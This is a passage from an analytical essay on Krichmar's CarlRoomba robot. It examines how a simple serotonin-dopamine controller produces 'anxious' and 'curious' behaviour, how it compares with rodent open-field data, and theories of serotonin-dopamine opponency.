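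| Situation when the bump occurs | S | D | Serotonin activity | Dopamine activity | Favoured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a run | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.29 | Withdrawal |
| After a long quiet period | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.39 | Withdrawal |
| Just after an object has been in view for three seconds | 1.0 | 1.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 | Exploration |

The bump sends 0.5 to both neurons in each case, but earlier events would make the robot head for a wall or its dock in the first two cases and into the open in the third.

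An object favours exploration more readily than a bump does, because it excites only dopamine. When both tonic levels are 1, a newly detected object leaves both neurons at 0.5, so neither kind of behaviour has an advantage. If the object stays in view for another second, tonic dopamine rises to 1.25 and puts the dopamine neuron ahead at 0.62. A brief glimpse may therefore have no clear effect, but a second or third detection favours exploration.

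Two of Krichmar's recorded runs show different responses to a bump. In a run with τ set to 1 for serotonin, an object appeared at 150 seconds, a bump followed at 160 seconds, and the robot explored. If the object stayed in view for three seconds, tonic dopamine would have been about 1.8 when the bump came, just above the 1.73 that dopamine needed. In a run with τ set to 1 for dopamine, a bump at 200 seconds made the robot look for its dock. Tonic dopamine could not build up in that run, and serotonin had not fully recovered from the flash.

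The real network is less predictable than this calculation because random baselines and feedback from the state neurons can change the result. CarlRoomba sometimes explored near the start of a run, when tonic serotonin was high. Krichmar attributes this to the robot starting out facing the object in the middle of the arena. In the simplified calculation, however, serotonin at that level favours withdrawal even when the robot detects an object.

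### What Krichmar set by hand

Krichmar ran preliminary simulations to choose weights that would keep network activity stable and make a burst of dopamine or serotonin strong enough to select an action. He chose the multipliers and time constants according to how often he expected events in a four-minute run. He intended one event that passed the filter to raise a tonic level for a long time, several to change the robot's general tendency, and a long gap between events to return it to neutral.

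Krichmar also set serotonin to 2.0 and dopamine to 1.0 at the start of every run, so the robot is prone to withdraw from the start. When it later begins to explore, he describes it as becoming familiar with the arena. In this model, familiarity amounts to time passing without many events that raise serotonin, because no part of the network represents the arena or the places the robot has visited. Serotonin would fall to 1.30 after a quiet minute whether the robot had crossed the room a hundred times or had never entered it before.

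In his 2015 slides, Krichmar suggests adding the controller to conventional control systems as a module. The designer would have to choose the events and routines for each system, and probably adjust the time constants too. A robot that met a new object every ten seconds would need different settings from a robot that met one every hour.

During a run, the controller stores the effects of events in five quantities, the three filter weights and the two tonic levels. All five drift back to 1 when nothing happens, so after a long enough quiet period the robot responds as though the earlier events had not occurred. Prince (2013) says in *Neuromodulation Based Control of an Autonomous Robot* that a similar controller needed no training in advance and learnt from its sensory inputs. For CarlRoomba, such "learning" would mean only getting used to events and changing how it tends to behave for a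 few minutes.

Krichmar acknowledges that CarlRoomba's model can't support conditioning or calculate expected rewards. If a flash of light followed every bump, the robot would not learn to treat a bump as a warning, and if exploring an object always brought a reward, it would not become more likely to explore. Krichmar proposes adding temporal-difference learning and then testing the robot on a task in which the rewarded choice changes partway through.

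## What the open-field experiments found

Krichmar tested seven versions of CarlRoomba in the open field. One was the balanced controller, with a time constant of 50 for both dopamine and serotonin. In each of four others, he changed one time constant so that one chemical's tonic level returned to rest more slowly or much faster. In each of the last two, he cut the connections through which one pair of state neurons inhibits its neuromodulator.

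Every run lasted 240 seconds in the dark 3.7-square-metre arena, and the lights came on for 10 seconds after about 120 seconds. The robot always started at its dock, facing the centre. Krichmar ran each version five times with different random numbers, for a total of 35 runs and 140 minutes of driving. CarlRoomba's repeat runs differed only in the random term in the state neurons and in what the robot happened to bump into or detect, so they were not separate individuals like Darwin VII's "subjects", which each began with their own connections.

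The first half of a run is hard to interpret because a robot that starts out facing the object in the middle may explore it straight away. Krichmar therefore compared the versions mainly by what they did after the light flashed. The flash came between 118 and 130 seconds into a run, so he aligned the runs to the flash before averaging them.

| Version | What Krichmar changed | Behaviour after the light |
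|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Nothing (both time constants 50) | Stayed by the dock and walls for 50 seconds, later returned to exploring |
| High serotonin | Serotonin time constant 150 | "Anxious" until the end of the run |
| Low serotonin | Serotonin time constant 1 | Briefly "anxious", then more exploration than in the balanced robot |
| High dopamine | Dopamine time constant 150 | Still reacted to the light, but explored more |
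| Low dopamine | Dopamine time constant 1 | Mostly "anxious", with occasional exploration |
| Medial prefrontal cut | "Anxious" states no longer inhibit serotonin | "Anxious" until the end of the run |
| Orbitofrontal cut | "Curious" states no longer inhibit dopamine | Mostly "curious", with no reaction to the light in about half the runs |

### The balanced robot

The robot made the same retreat to the dock and walls in all five balanced runs. By 100 seconds after the flash, it was spending more than half its time crossing the centre or investigating the object there. Krichmar compares this with the mice that Fonio and colleagues watched, which also went from nest to walls to centre.

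The evidence for the return to exploration comes from a fairly short period of driving. Krichmar places the return at roughly 200 seconds into the run, which leaves 40 seconds. The figure of more than half applies to a point 100 seconds after the flash, when only 10 to 22 seconds remained.

The two experiments also measured different things. Researchers score a mouse by its position, whereas Krichmar's charts show which routine the robot was running, with two routines counted as "anxious" and two as "curious". Position and routine usually correspond, but the find-home routine begins with random movement, which can take the robot through the middle of the arena while it is still counted as anxious. Tracking the robot from above and scoring its position, as researchers do with rodents, would have made the comparison much closer.

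### Slower and faster serotonin reuptake

Krichmar raised the serotonin time constant to test a suggestion by Jasinska and colleagues that poor serotonin reuptake makes stress harder to cope with. The robot reacted to the light and never went back to exploring.

"Never" here means not within two minutes. If we ignore bumps, the controller's equations imply that tonic serotonin would be about 1.8 when the run ended, compared with 1.1 in the balanced robot. It would take about seven minutes after the flash to fall to 1.1. A longer run might have shown a slow recovery, unless frequent bumps kept raising serotonin.

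Krichmar compares the robot with mice that lack the 5-HT1A receptor. When serotonin reaches this receptor on a serotonin neuron, the neuron fires less, so Krichmar reasons that mice without the receptor have more serotonin. Heisler and colleagues found that such mice spent less time in the centre of an open field and, like the robot, were less likely to approach a new object. But the receptor is also found on cells that receive serotonin, so these mice differ from normal ones in more than the amount of serotonin.

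Removing the serotonin transporter, the protein responsible for reuptake, from animals is closer to what Krichmar did to the robot. *BDNF Overexpression in the Ventral Hippocampus Promotes Antidepressant- and Anxiolytic-Like Activity* (2021) reports that rats without the transporter spent less time in the centre of an open field than normal rats. They moved as far and as fast, so reduced movement can't explain the difference. *More and Less Fear in Serotonin Transporter Knockout Mice* (2025) reports a similar result for mice on the elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. Mice without the transporter spent 3.5% of their time on the open arms, compared with 7.6% for normal mice, but they also moved less.

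So far this supports the robot as a model, but many anxiety drugs work by blocking the same transporter. *Concordance and incongruence in preclinical anxiety models* (2016), a set of meta-analyses of rodent studies, confirmed that the effects of altering the transporter gene conflict with the use of transporter blockers to reduce anxiety. CarlRoomba's controller has one number for reuptake, and raising it makes the robot more withdrawn. If that number stood for the drug as well as the missing gene, the model would predict that the drug makes patients worse. One possible explanation is that these drugs usually take weeks to help and the brain adapts in the meantime. CarlRoomba has nothing that adapts over weeks, so it can at best model the missing gene.

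With the serotonin time constant at 1, the light still produced a burst of serotonin and some withdrawal, but the robot soon went back to the open floor and the object. Krichmar compares this with acute tryptophan depletion, a diet that temporarily lowers serotonin and has made people less averse to harm and more willing to take risks. The resemblance is loose, because one of the two experiments he cites, by Crockett and colleagues, was about how people react to unfairness.

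Rats in an open field would be a better comparison, but their behavior was the opposite of the robot's. Blokland and colleagues found that tryptophan depletion made rats more anxious. Krichmar acknowledges this and suggests that the dose explains it, because depletion lowers serotonin by about 40% in rats and by 80–90% in humans. He proposes running the robot with a more moderate change in the time constant.

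That experiment probably wouldn't resolve the conflict. The explanation requires a moderate drop in serotonin to increase anxiety and a large drop to reduce it, but nothing in CarlRoomba's equations produces such a reversal. At every level, less tonic serotonin means a weaker push towards the walls and less inhibition of dopamine. A moderate time constant should therefore give behaviour between that of the balanced robot and the low-serotonin one. Either the rats' anxiety had another cause, perhaps that Blokland and colleagues depleted them repeatedly, or the model lacks something that matters in rats.

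### More and less dopamine

Raising the dopamine time constant made the robot more exploratory, but it still reacted to the light. In the run Krichmar describes, the flash raised serotonin, which suppressed dopamine. Three events then passed the attentional filter at about 180, 200 and 220 seconds, and each set off strong dopamine activity and exploration. Across the five runs, the robot sometimes drove into the middle during the flash or just after it, which Krichmar describes as taking more risks.

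He compares this robot with rats given cocaine, which raises dopamine. Carey and colleagues found that the drug made rats more active in an open field and more inclined to explore a new object. But cocaine also blocks the reuptake of serotonin and noradrenaline, so the equivalent change in CarlRoomba would lengthen the serotonin time constant too. The published runs don't include that combination.

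Extra dopamine had a smaller effect than the other changes. Krichmar predicts from this that in animals the anxiety system partly restrains the curiosity system. This is reasonable to look for, but he had built the restraint into the model by including an inhibitory connection from serotonin to dopamine and none from dopamine to serotonin.

With the dopamine time constant at 1, withdrawal dominated. An object could still trigger exploration, as one did at 180 seconds in the run Krichmar shows, because the burst of dopamine remained. Krichmar compares this behavior with results from quite different tasks. Denk and colleagues found that rats with blocked dopamine would not climb a barrier to reach a larger reward. Roussos and colleagues found that people with a gene variant that lowers dopamine in the prefrontal cortex took fewer risks when gambling. Krichmar says the rat result "might be interpreted"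 as reluctance to take risks. It could equally be reluctance to make an effort, which has no equivalent in the robot.

### Cutting the frontal connections

Without the medial prefrontal connection, which normally inhibits serotonin, the robot was "anxious" almost all the time, even though serotonin's time constant was still 50. In every run, the light triggered withdrawal that lasted to the end. Without the orbitofrontal connection, which normally inhibits dopamine, the robot explored more and sometimes did not react to the flash. Krichmar reports that this happened in about half the runs, which must mean two or three of the five.

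The equations help explain why. Suppose the robot detects an object after a long quiet spell, so both tonic levels are 1. Even idle state neurons have an activity of about 0.3 each, so each pair lowers the input to its neuromodulator by about 0.6. Cutting a connection removes that reduction.

| Version | Serotonin activity | Dopamine activity | Favoured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.23 | 0.34 | Exploration, narrowly |
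| Medial prefrontal cut | 0.50 | 0.23 | Withdrawal |
| Orbitofrontal cut | 0.23 | 0.63 | Exploration |

After the medial prefrontal cut, the robot tends to go to the wall even when it meets an object, which excites only dopamine, because serotonin starts higher and also suppresses dopamine. After the orbitofrontal cut, serotonin is still connected to dopamine, so a strong enough burst of serotonin can still produce withdrawal. This agrees with Krichmar's explanation of why one cut had a more complete effect than the other.

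For the medial prefrontal result, he cites an experiment in which Amat and colleagues gave rats shocks to the tail. When the researchers inactivated the medial prefrontal cortex, rats that could control the shock no longer kept serotonin in check. This supports the general idea that the frontal cortex inhibits the raphe nuclei. But control mattered in that experiment, and CarlRoomba can't control its light, which stays on for 10 seconds whatever the robot does. Choosing to follow a wall is enough to trigger the inhibition, whether or not it does any good.

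Lacroix and colleagues came closer to testing Krichmar's result, and their rats did not behave like the robot. Lesions of the medial prefrontal cortex did not make rats more anxious in the open field or other tests of untrained fear, but did in tests that involved conditioning, in which an animal learns that something predicts harm. Krichmar answers that his model can't support conditioning.

The lack of conditioning explains why the robot can't show the increase in learned fear that the rats showed, but it doesn't explain why the robot should become more anxious in the open field, where the rats did not.

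A better defence is that the two injuries were different. Lacroix and colleagues damaged a region of the rats' brains, while Krichmar cut one set of connections leaving the simulated region and kept its neurons. Reproducing the rats' injury in CarlRoomba would mean deleting the wall-follow and find-home neurons. The robot would then have only its two "curious" routines and could not be "anxious" at all. That doesn't match the rats either, and it shows how little of the real region those two neurons represent.

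The orbitofrontal comparison is the loosest of all. Riceberg and Shapiro found that rats with orbitofrontal lesions had trouble when the rewarded choice changed only occasionally. When it changed often, the rats switched after each loss. Krichmar likens the robot's persistence with "curious" behaviour to these results and says the robot treated all events as highly rewarding. But CarlRoomba receives no rewards, so it cannot lose an expectation of reward.

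### From similar behaviour to a similar mechanism

Krichmar concludes that opposition between serotonin and dopamine can produce anxious and curious behaviour like that of animals. The runs support this as a claim about what is possible, but several features of the design weaken the inference that animals work this way.

He decided beforehand that wall following and docking were "anxious" and gave serotonin a strong connection to exactly those two states. When he made serotonin last longer, the robot showed more "anxious" behaviour, which mostly confirmed that the connection worked. The outcome wasn't guaranteed, because the random term or many bumps could have hidden the effect, but it would have been surprising if serotonin had made this robot bolder.

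The timing was also partly his choice, since he had tuned the selection threshold and the balanced time constants to suit a four-minute run. He chose the other time constants to demonstrate what high and low levels might do. The fact that the retreat and recovery fit between the flash and the end of the run is therefore weak evidence about how long such a recovery takes in a mouse.

The comparison is also qualitative. Krichmar gives averages and standard errors for the robot, but he doesn't compare them with measurements from mice or say how large a difference would have counted as a failure.

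Barbara Webb built robot crickets to study how real crickets find a singing mate. In a 2001 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, she described seven dimensions on which robot models of animals differ, which are useful for sorting out such questions.

| Dimension | Question | CarlRoomba |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the model address a question about real animals? | Yes, how serotonin, dopamine and frontal cortex affect coping with stress |
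| Level | What do its units represent? | Whole neuromodulatory systems and types of behaviour |
| Generality | How many kinds of animal should it apply to? | Vertebrates in general, with comparisons to mice, rats and people |
| Abstraction | How much detail does it leave out? | Nearly all of it, with 12 neurons |
| Structural accuracy | Do its parts work as the animal's do? | Layout based on brain research, weights and time constants chosen by hand |
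| Performance match | Does it behave as the animal does? | Roughly, in the order of places it visits |
| Medium | What is it made of? | A wheeled robot in a real arena |

A low score on one dimension isn't necessarily a fault. Krichmar wanted a minimal model, and its 12 neurons are few enough to trace why the robot did something. Structural accuracy and performance match are separate dimensions because a robot can behave like an animal for entirely different reasons.

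In the 1940s Grey Walter built robot "tortoises" with a light sensor, a contact switch and a simple analogue circuit. They steered towards light, backed away from obstacles and returned to a lit hutch when their batteries ran low. Chen, Hwu and colleagues discuss them in *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* (2020), a review that Krichmar co-wrote, and conclude that a simple circuit can produce natural-looking behaviour if it interacts with real surroundings. This is also a reason not to infer much from CarlRoomba's resemblance to a mouse, since a tortoise with no serotonin system can look like an animal going home when it heads for its hutch.

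Krichmar's best reply is the results of cutting the connections. He didn't assign a behaviour to either cut or directly program the difference between them, and serotonin's time constant stayed the same, so the robot's failure to recover came from how the parts interact. Chen and colleagues see this kind of simulated lesion as a main strength of neurorobots, because researchers can disturb any part of the network and watch how behaviour changes. Randall Beer's group did this with a simulated insect and found that its fast gaits came from a central rhythm, while its slow ones depended more on its senses.

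I find the results of the cuts less surprising than those of the insect, because removing inhibition from a 12-neuron network would be likely to increase whatever it restrained.

 

Still, the medial prefrontal cut yields a testable prediction that an animal without this brake should avoid open areas. The nearest rat experiment, by Lacroix and colleagues, counts against it. The robot result therefore fits the animal data poorly, as one of the two worst matches, even though it depends least on Krichmar's labels. A fairer test would silence only the connection from the medial prefrontal cortex to the raphe nuclei in a rodent. Chen and colleagues mention optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off, as a method for this kind of manipulation.

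### The Georgia Southern robots

Researchers at Georgia Southern University rebuilt Krichmar's simpler 2012 controller, first in *Control of autonomous robots using the principles of neuromodulation* and then in Muhammad's thesis. Their work shows that the scheme can run on another robot, in a cluttered room, with code written by other people. It doesn't replicate the open-field results, because it included no flash of light, cut connections or comparison with rodent data.

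*Applying Spiking Neural Network Simulation to Neuromodulatory Autonomous Robot Control* (Muhammad, 2014) uses the word "mood" for the caution or boldness built into each robot. In the thesis's five-minute runs, the risk-averse robot mostly followed walls. It explored one object briefly, then looked for its dock until a timer ended the search. The risk-taking robot spent most of its run exploring and never tried to go home.

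He then put up to four robots in the room together, which Krichmar had not done. A risk-taking robot detected a risk-averse one and followed it, while the risk-averse robot kept to the wall and looked for its dock. The explore-object routine explains the following, because it drives the robot towards objects and another robot counts as an object. Muhammad calls the follower's actions predatory, but a simple rule can easily look like a motive when the object moves. In another run, a risk-taking robot approached a person, who walked away.

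Muhammad also replaced the simple neurons with spiking ones, which send separate pulses as real neurons do. The largest network he used on the robots had 2,804 neurons, including 1,000 each for dopamine and serotonin. An inhibitory connection linked those two groups, based on Krichmar's 2013 model. The robots' behaviour was broadly similar to their behaviour with the simple neurons. With more than 5,000 neurons, however, the robot's choices no longer followed the levels of the neuromodulators and became more random.

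In one spiking run with a group of three, the robot wired to take risks had mostly serotonin activity throughout, contrary to its label. Muhammad suggests that the neurons needed tuning and that the robot kept detecting the docking station's beam, which excites serotonin. If the second explanation is right, the surroundings overrode the "mood" he had set. This run is more informative than those that went as planned because it shows that wiring alone doesn't determine how such a robot behaves. But he shows only one run for each combination of robots, so how often this would happen is unknown.

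### How well the open-field test measures anxiety

All the rodent comparisons assume that an animal near the wall is anxious. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (Gencturk and Unal, 2024) reviews doubts about the construct validity of such tests, meaning whether they measure what researchers intend them to. A common criticism is that researchers interpret rodent behaviour using concepts designed for diagnosing people.

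Researchers can check an animal test of anxiety by giving the animals drugs known to relieve anxiety in humans. Rosso, Wirz, Loretan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of common mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, reviewed 814 mouse studies of 25 such drugs. Only two of 17 common measures, taken from the open field and other tests, reliably detected the drugs' effects. For most drugs and measures, both the size and the direction of the effect varied considerably between studies.

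Some of the same researchers then studied how scientists explain such contradictory results, in *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* (Rosso, Herrera and colleagues, 2024). HARKing is short for hypothesising after the results are known. The researchers examined 206 papers on diazepam (Valium), which calms at low doses and sedates at high ones. In 85 open-field results, diazepam increased the number of floor squares a mouse crossed, and in 66 results, at comparable doses, it decreased that number.

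The stated purpose of the test varied with the outcome. Among papers that gave a reason for using the measure, 28 of 49 described it as a test of anxiety when mice crossed more squares, and 51 of 55 described it as a test of movement when they crossed fewer. None of the 206 papers described diazepam's effect as unexpected. Selective publication could explain part of the pattern. But Rosso, Herrera and colleagues estimate that even if 30% of researchers had withheld unwelcome results, 35% of those who gave a clear purpose for the open-field measure had settled on that purpose after seeing their results.

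This evidence covers squares crossed, but the measure closest to Krichmar's comparison is time in the centre. A mouse can cross many squares while staying near the wall. It helps to report both measures because, in the study of rats without the serotonin transporter, those rats differed in where they went but not in how far they travelled.

Krichmar was also more careful than many of the mouse researchers. He fixed the meaning of each routine in advance, so he could not call wall following "anxious" in one version and merely "active" in another. He reported two animal results that disagreed with his robot's, although he came up with his explanations for them afterwards.

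The human version of the test has similar problems. *Approach–Avoidance Conflict Paradigms in Animal and Human Studies of Anxiety* (2025) describes an experiment on a football field in which people with agoraphobia, or with high sensitivity to anxiety, kept closer to the edge and entered the centre less often than others. This fits the rodent interpretation, but the link between keeping to the edge and several measures of anxiety was weak and inconsistent. According to the review, there is too little evidence that the test reliably measures anxiety in people.

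Gencturk and Unal recommend tying tests to simpler patterns of behaviour instead of whole disorders. For the open field, that pattern is thigmotaxis, the tendency to stay close to walls. In these terms, CarlRoomba's balanced runs resemble a mouse's movements in one respect, since both include a period near the walls followed by trips into the centre. This resemblance doesn't depend on whether the mouse is anxious.

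## Whether dopamine and serotonin are opponents

CarlRoomba's controller is based on the assumption that, in real brains, dopamine drives approach, while serotonin drives withdrawal and suppresses dopamine. The closest precedent is a theory published in 1983 by the British psychiatrist Bill Deakin, in which dopamine promotes approach, while serotonin from the dorsal raphe nucleus opposes it and helps the animal avoid threats.

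A neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second, so a system that signals good events by firing faster has little room to signal bad ones by firing slower. A second, opposed system can signal the bad events instead. Researchers disagree about whether serotonin is that second system and about what it would signal.

### Average reward and average punishment

Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, put the idea into equations. They began with the prediction error that dopamine bursts follow. The standard version treats life as a series of separate trials, so they used one that suits continuous experience and compares each reward with the recent average:

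error = reward now − average reward + prediction now − previous prediction

average reward = ω × reward now + (1 − ω) × previous average

Here ω, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average follows recent rewards. The average is subtracted, so any signal that represents it works against the dopamine burst. Daw and colleagues proposed that tonic serotonin is this signal.

Suppose a hungry animal gets a reward of 1 every second and then the rewards stop. Nothing announces them, so the two predictions cancel. With ω at 0.1, the equations give these values:

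| Moment | Reward | Average reward (tonic serotonin) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First second with reward | 1 | 0.10 | +0.90 |
| 20th second with reward | 1 | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| First second without reward | 0 | 0.79 | −0.79 |
| 20th second without reward | 0 | 0.11 | −0.11 |

The psychologists Solomon and Corbit had described the same pattern in 1974. Pleasure fades while the rewards continue, disappointment follows when they stop, and then the disappointment fades too.

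For punishment, Daw and colleagues proposed a mirror image:

| | Phasic burst | Tonic level |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Error in predicted reward | Average punishment |
| Serotonin | Error in predicted punishment | Average reward |

They acknowledged that this half was speculative. Nobody had found a clear phasic serotonin signal of this kind. The case for tonic dopamine was that dopamine rises after an animal receives foot shocks, which is hard to explain if dopamine signals only reward. The measurement method is too slow to detect short bursts, so it was natural to interpret the rise as slow.

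Avery and Krichmar describe this model's tonic signals correctly, but Krichmar and Hwu reverse them, with tonic dopamine following reward and tonic serotonin following punishment. The reversed version is closer to CarlRoomba, in which a threat raises tonic serotonin. In the original 2002 model, a flash of light would cause a burst of serotonin, as it does in the robot, but the slow rise afterwards would be in dopamine. CarlRoomba's long retreat after the flash depends on tonic serotonin, so the original model does not support that part of the design.

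Avery and Krichmar say that researchers have also struggled to find data supporting the roles the model gives to tonic and phasic signals. Daw and colleagues themselves noted an awkward result from Wilkinson and colleagues, who found that depleting serotonin weakened animals' learned fear of a place but strengthened their fear of a specific warning signal. A single serotonin signal for punishment would not obviously produce both effects.

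### Whether to act and what is at stake

Dayan later gave up the symmetrical model, which *Opponency Revisited* (Boureau and Dayan, 2010) calls "not tenable". The model dealt with learned habits, but animals also have inborn responses, such as approaching food, that can compete with what they have learned. Reward and punishment are also asymmetrical, because an animal that learns to get food keeps receiving it, while one that learns to avoid shocks no longer experiences the shocks that taught it.

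They were also responding to experiments that separated whether an outcome is good or bad from whether the animal has to act or hold back. Earlier theories had conflated the two. Separating them gives four kinds of situation.

| | Act | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| To gain a reward | Press a lever for food | Leave the lever alone because pressing it cancels the food |
| To avoid a punishment | Run to another room before a shock | Stop pressing a lever that now brings a shock |

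Animals easily learn to press for food and to hold back to avoid a shock. Pressing to avoid a shock and holding back to get food are harder to learn, because the inborn tendency is to approach what is good and keep still when something bad is likely. Boureau and Dayan link dopamine with acting for reward. They link serotonin mainly with holding back, and treat its link with punishment as uncertain.

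Running from a shock takes vigorous action but brings no reward, so it needs an explanation. Boureau and Dayan suggest that the baseline shifts. If the animal expects an outcome of −5 and reaches a safe place worth 0, the result is 5 better than expected. Dopamine can then reinforce the escape just as it reinforces finding food.

This matters for CarlRoomba because none of its four routines involves holding back. Even the "anxious" ones keep the robot moving, and searching for a safe place is active avoidance, which Boureau and Dayan associate with dopamine. A robot built on their scheme would need a routine for stopping, which serotonin should favour. Some of the human evidence also concerns holding back, since Crockett's volunteers failed to withhold a response in a task that did not involve retreating.

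Krichmar also drew on a 2009 proposal by Tops and colleagues that serotonin opposes the activating neuromodulators, including dopamine, and produces a drive to withdraw. That drive doesn't depend on punishment. A rat that has eaten its fill in a safe cage may go back to its nest and rest, and Boureau and Dayan cite evidence connecting serotonin with this kind of inactivity after eating. Deakin's theory gives no particular reason to expect serotonin to rise there, because there is no threat. A charged battery would be an obvious equivalent of a full stomach for CarlRoomba, but only light and bumps excite its serotonin system.

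### Serotonin as a time horizon

Kenji Doya's scheme, also from 2002, doesn't make the two chemicals opponents at all. As OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from his institute in Okinawa, explains, it starts from the idea that neuromodulators broadcast global signals and settings for learning. Dopamine carries the prediction error and acetylcholine sets the learning rate, while serotonin and noradrenaline each control one other number:

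- **Serotonin** sets the discount factor, γ. A reward of r that is k seconds away is worth γ^k × r now, so a γ close to 1 gives the animal a long time horizon.
- **Noradrenaline** sets how random choices are, through a number β. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value). If two options are worth 1 and 0.5, the animal picks the better one 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 10.

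The difference from Krichmar's scheme is clearest when both make definite predictions. Suppose a robot beside a wall can take a charge worth 1 immediately, or cross an empty, safe floor and get a charge worth 3 after ten seconds. The values of γ below are invented.

| | Low serotonin | High serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ in Doya's scheme | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Value now of the distant charge | 0.59 | 1.80 |
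| Behaviour in Doya's scheme | Stays by the wall | Crosses the floor |
| Behaviour in Krichmar's scheme | More likely to cross | More likely to stay by the wall |

The same rise in serotonin sends one robot across the room and keeps the other at the wall.

The two schemes can also agree. If the robot can take a charge worth 1 now but will suffer harm worth −2 ten seconds later, the discounted total is +0.61 when γ is 0.85 and −0.20 when γ is 0.95. More serotonin then makes the robot refuse the charge in both schemes, in Doya's because a higher γ gives the later harm more weight, and in Krichmar's because serotonin favours withdrawal. An experiment in which low serotonin makes people careless about later harm is therefore consistent with both.

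Experiments with delayed rewards are more useful, and they support Doya's view. Avery and Krichmar review several in which people with lowered serotonin were more likely to take a small reward immediately than wait for a larger one. Miyazaki and colleagues found that rats waited longer when their serotonin neurons were more active, a result that later inspired a robot. CarlRoomba can't reproduce either finding because it doesn't predict rewards and therefore can't discount delayed ones.

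Doya's assignments are not settled either. Later models have assigned control of the learning rate to serotonin or noradrenaline instead of acetylcholine. Doya's proposal that serotonin sets the time horizon also doesn't explain why lowered serotonin should reduce the effect of an immediate punishment.

### Opposed behaviour without direct inhibition

Some of the best evidence against building opponency into a robot comes from Krichmar's own laboratory, which made agents that played games of conflict. *Reciprocity and Retaliation in Social Games with Adaptive Agents* (Krichmar, 2011) states the assumption behind these agents, that dopamine tracks expected reward and serotonin tracks expected cost. *Effect of Neuromodulation on Performance in Game Playing* (Asher, Zaldivar and Krichmar, 2010) used the game Hawk-Dove, in which two players reach a territory and each chooses to "escalate" (fight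 for it) or "display" (offer to share it). If only one escalates, that player gets the whole territory. If both display, they split it, and if both escalate, they risk injury.

Asher, Craig and colleagues (2013), in *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making*, describe the network. Input neurons represent the state of the game, and two action neurons compete to escalate or display. A reward neuron stands for dopamine and a cost neuron for serotonin. Neither inhibits the other. Their average activity amplifies the inputs and the competition between actions, as a phasic burst does in CARL, and it also scales learning:

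Δw = α × nm × pre × post × R

Here nm is that average activity, α is the learning rate, and pre and post mean the same as in Darwin VII's rule. R depends on how far the outcome of the game differed from the reward and cost that the two neurons predicted, so learning almost stops when they predict well.

After training, the agent tended to escalate when the reward neuron was more active than the cost neuron, and to display when it was not. Someone who recorded only those two neurons would see what looks like opponency. Avery and Krichmar conclude that a trade-off between reward and cost in the environment can produce opposed behaviour without direct opposition between the systems.

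Suppose the territory is worth 1 and the opponent escalates half the time. Displaying gains 0.25 on average. Escalating gains 0.5 minus half the expected loss from a fight, which comes to 0.40 if that loss is 0.2 but only 0.10 if it is 0.8. Displaying is therefore the better choice in the harsher environment, and an agent that learns from its results will switch to it without any connection from serotonin to dopamine.

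CarlRoomba has that wire, and none of Krichmar's seven versions removed it. The published equations give an idea of what would happen. These figures are for the moment of a bump, with feedback from the state neurons left out:

| Situation | Serotonin activity | Dopamine activity with the connection | Dopamine activity without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the flash (tonic serotonin 2.1, dopamine 1) | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
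| After a long quiet period (both tonic levels 1) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Without the inhibitory connection, serotonin would still be stronger than dopamine after the flash, though by less. After a quiet period the two would be equal, and the robot's behavior would depend on chance. So the inhibition mainly makes a calm robot more cautious, and most of the difference between the frightened robot and the calm one could remain without it.

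Removing simulated serotonin had a much larger effect in Hawk-Dove, making the agent escalate almost every time. Krichmar's group compared this with people who cooperated less, or rejected more unfair offers, after a diet lowered their serotonin. The group then had the chance to test people on the same game.

### People with lowered serotonin against a robot

Eight healthy adults played Hawk-Dove and Chicken on two days, one of them after acute tryptophan depletion, a diet that lowers serotonin. In Chicken, two toy cars drive at each other and each player decides whether to swerve. The opponent was the adaptive network, which sometimes ran on a computer and sometimes controlled a physical robot. The diet clearly worked, since blood tryptophan was 5–8 micromoles per litre after depletion and 51–182 without it.

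Unlike the damaged network, the people as a group were no more aggressive when their serotonin was lowered, and their ability to judge costs appeared unchanged. They responded about as strongly to the computer version as to the robot.

Against the ordinary network, people tended to repeat a choice that had worked and change one that hadn't. When the researchers disabled the network's simulated serotonin system, making it aggressive, people switched to tit-for-tat, copying its last move. Asher and colleagues see this as retaliation and connect it with the rejection of unfair offers by people with depleted serotonin. But the comparison was between two kinds of opponent, and people ordinarily retaliate against an aggressive player at any level of serotonin.

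In a second analysis, the researchers fitted a statistical model that let the effect of depletion vary between people. It sorted the eight participants into two groups, one that escalated more after depletion and one that escalated less, with nobody in between. The researchers argue that the small sample doesn't weaken this result, because the model uses many decisions from each person. Those decisions can show that someone played differently on two days, but not that serotonin was the reason, since each person had only one depleted session and could have changed strategy through practice or mood. Other studies have found that personality affects the response to depletion, so the two groups may be real, but eight people are too few to establish them.

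The laboratory also had people play Stag Hunt, a game that rewards cooperation, against an agent that kept separate estimates of reward and cost. People took longer over their moves against this agent than against four opponents with fixed strategies. This is a reason to use adaptive opponents in experiments, but any agent that learned convincingly might have had the same effect, so the result isn't evidence that serotonin computes cost.

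### What recordings and newer experiments support

Reasonable evidence suggests that serotonin directly inhibits dopamine. Daw and colleagues reviewed evidence that serotonin acts against dopamine both where dopamine neurons start and in the regions they reach. They found much less evidence that dopamine inhibits serotonin, which fits the one-way connection in CarlRoomba. However, some experiments found that more serotonin in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, increased dopamine there.

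In 2024 a group led by Robert Malenka at Stanford University tested dopamine and serotonin together in mice. Reward raised dopamine and lowered serotonin in the nucleus accumbens. When the researchers used light to increase the dopamine signal and reduce the serotonin signal at the same time, the mice learned faster and performed more reliably. The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning* compares dopamine to an accelerator and serotonin to a brake on the signal that something is rewarding.

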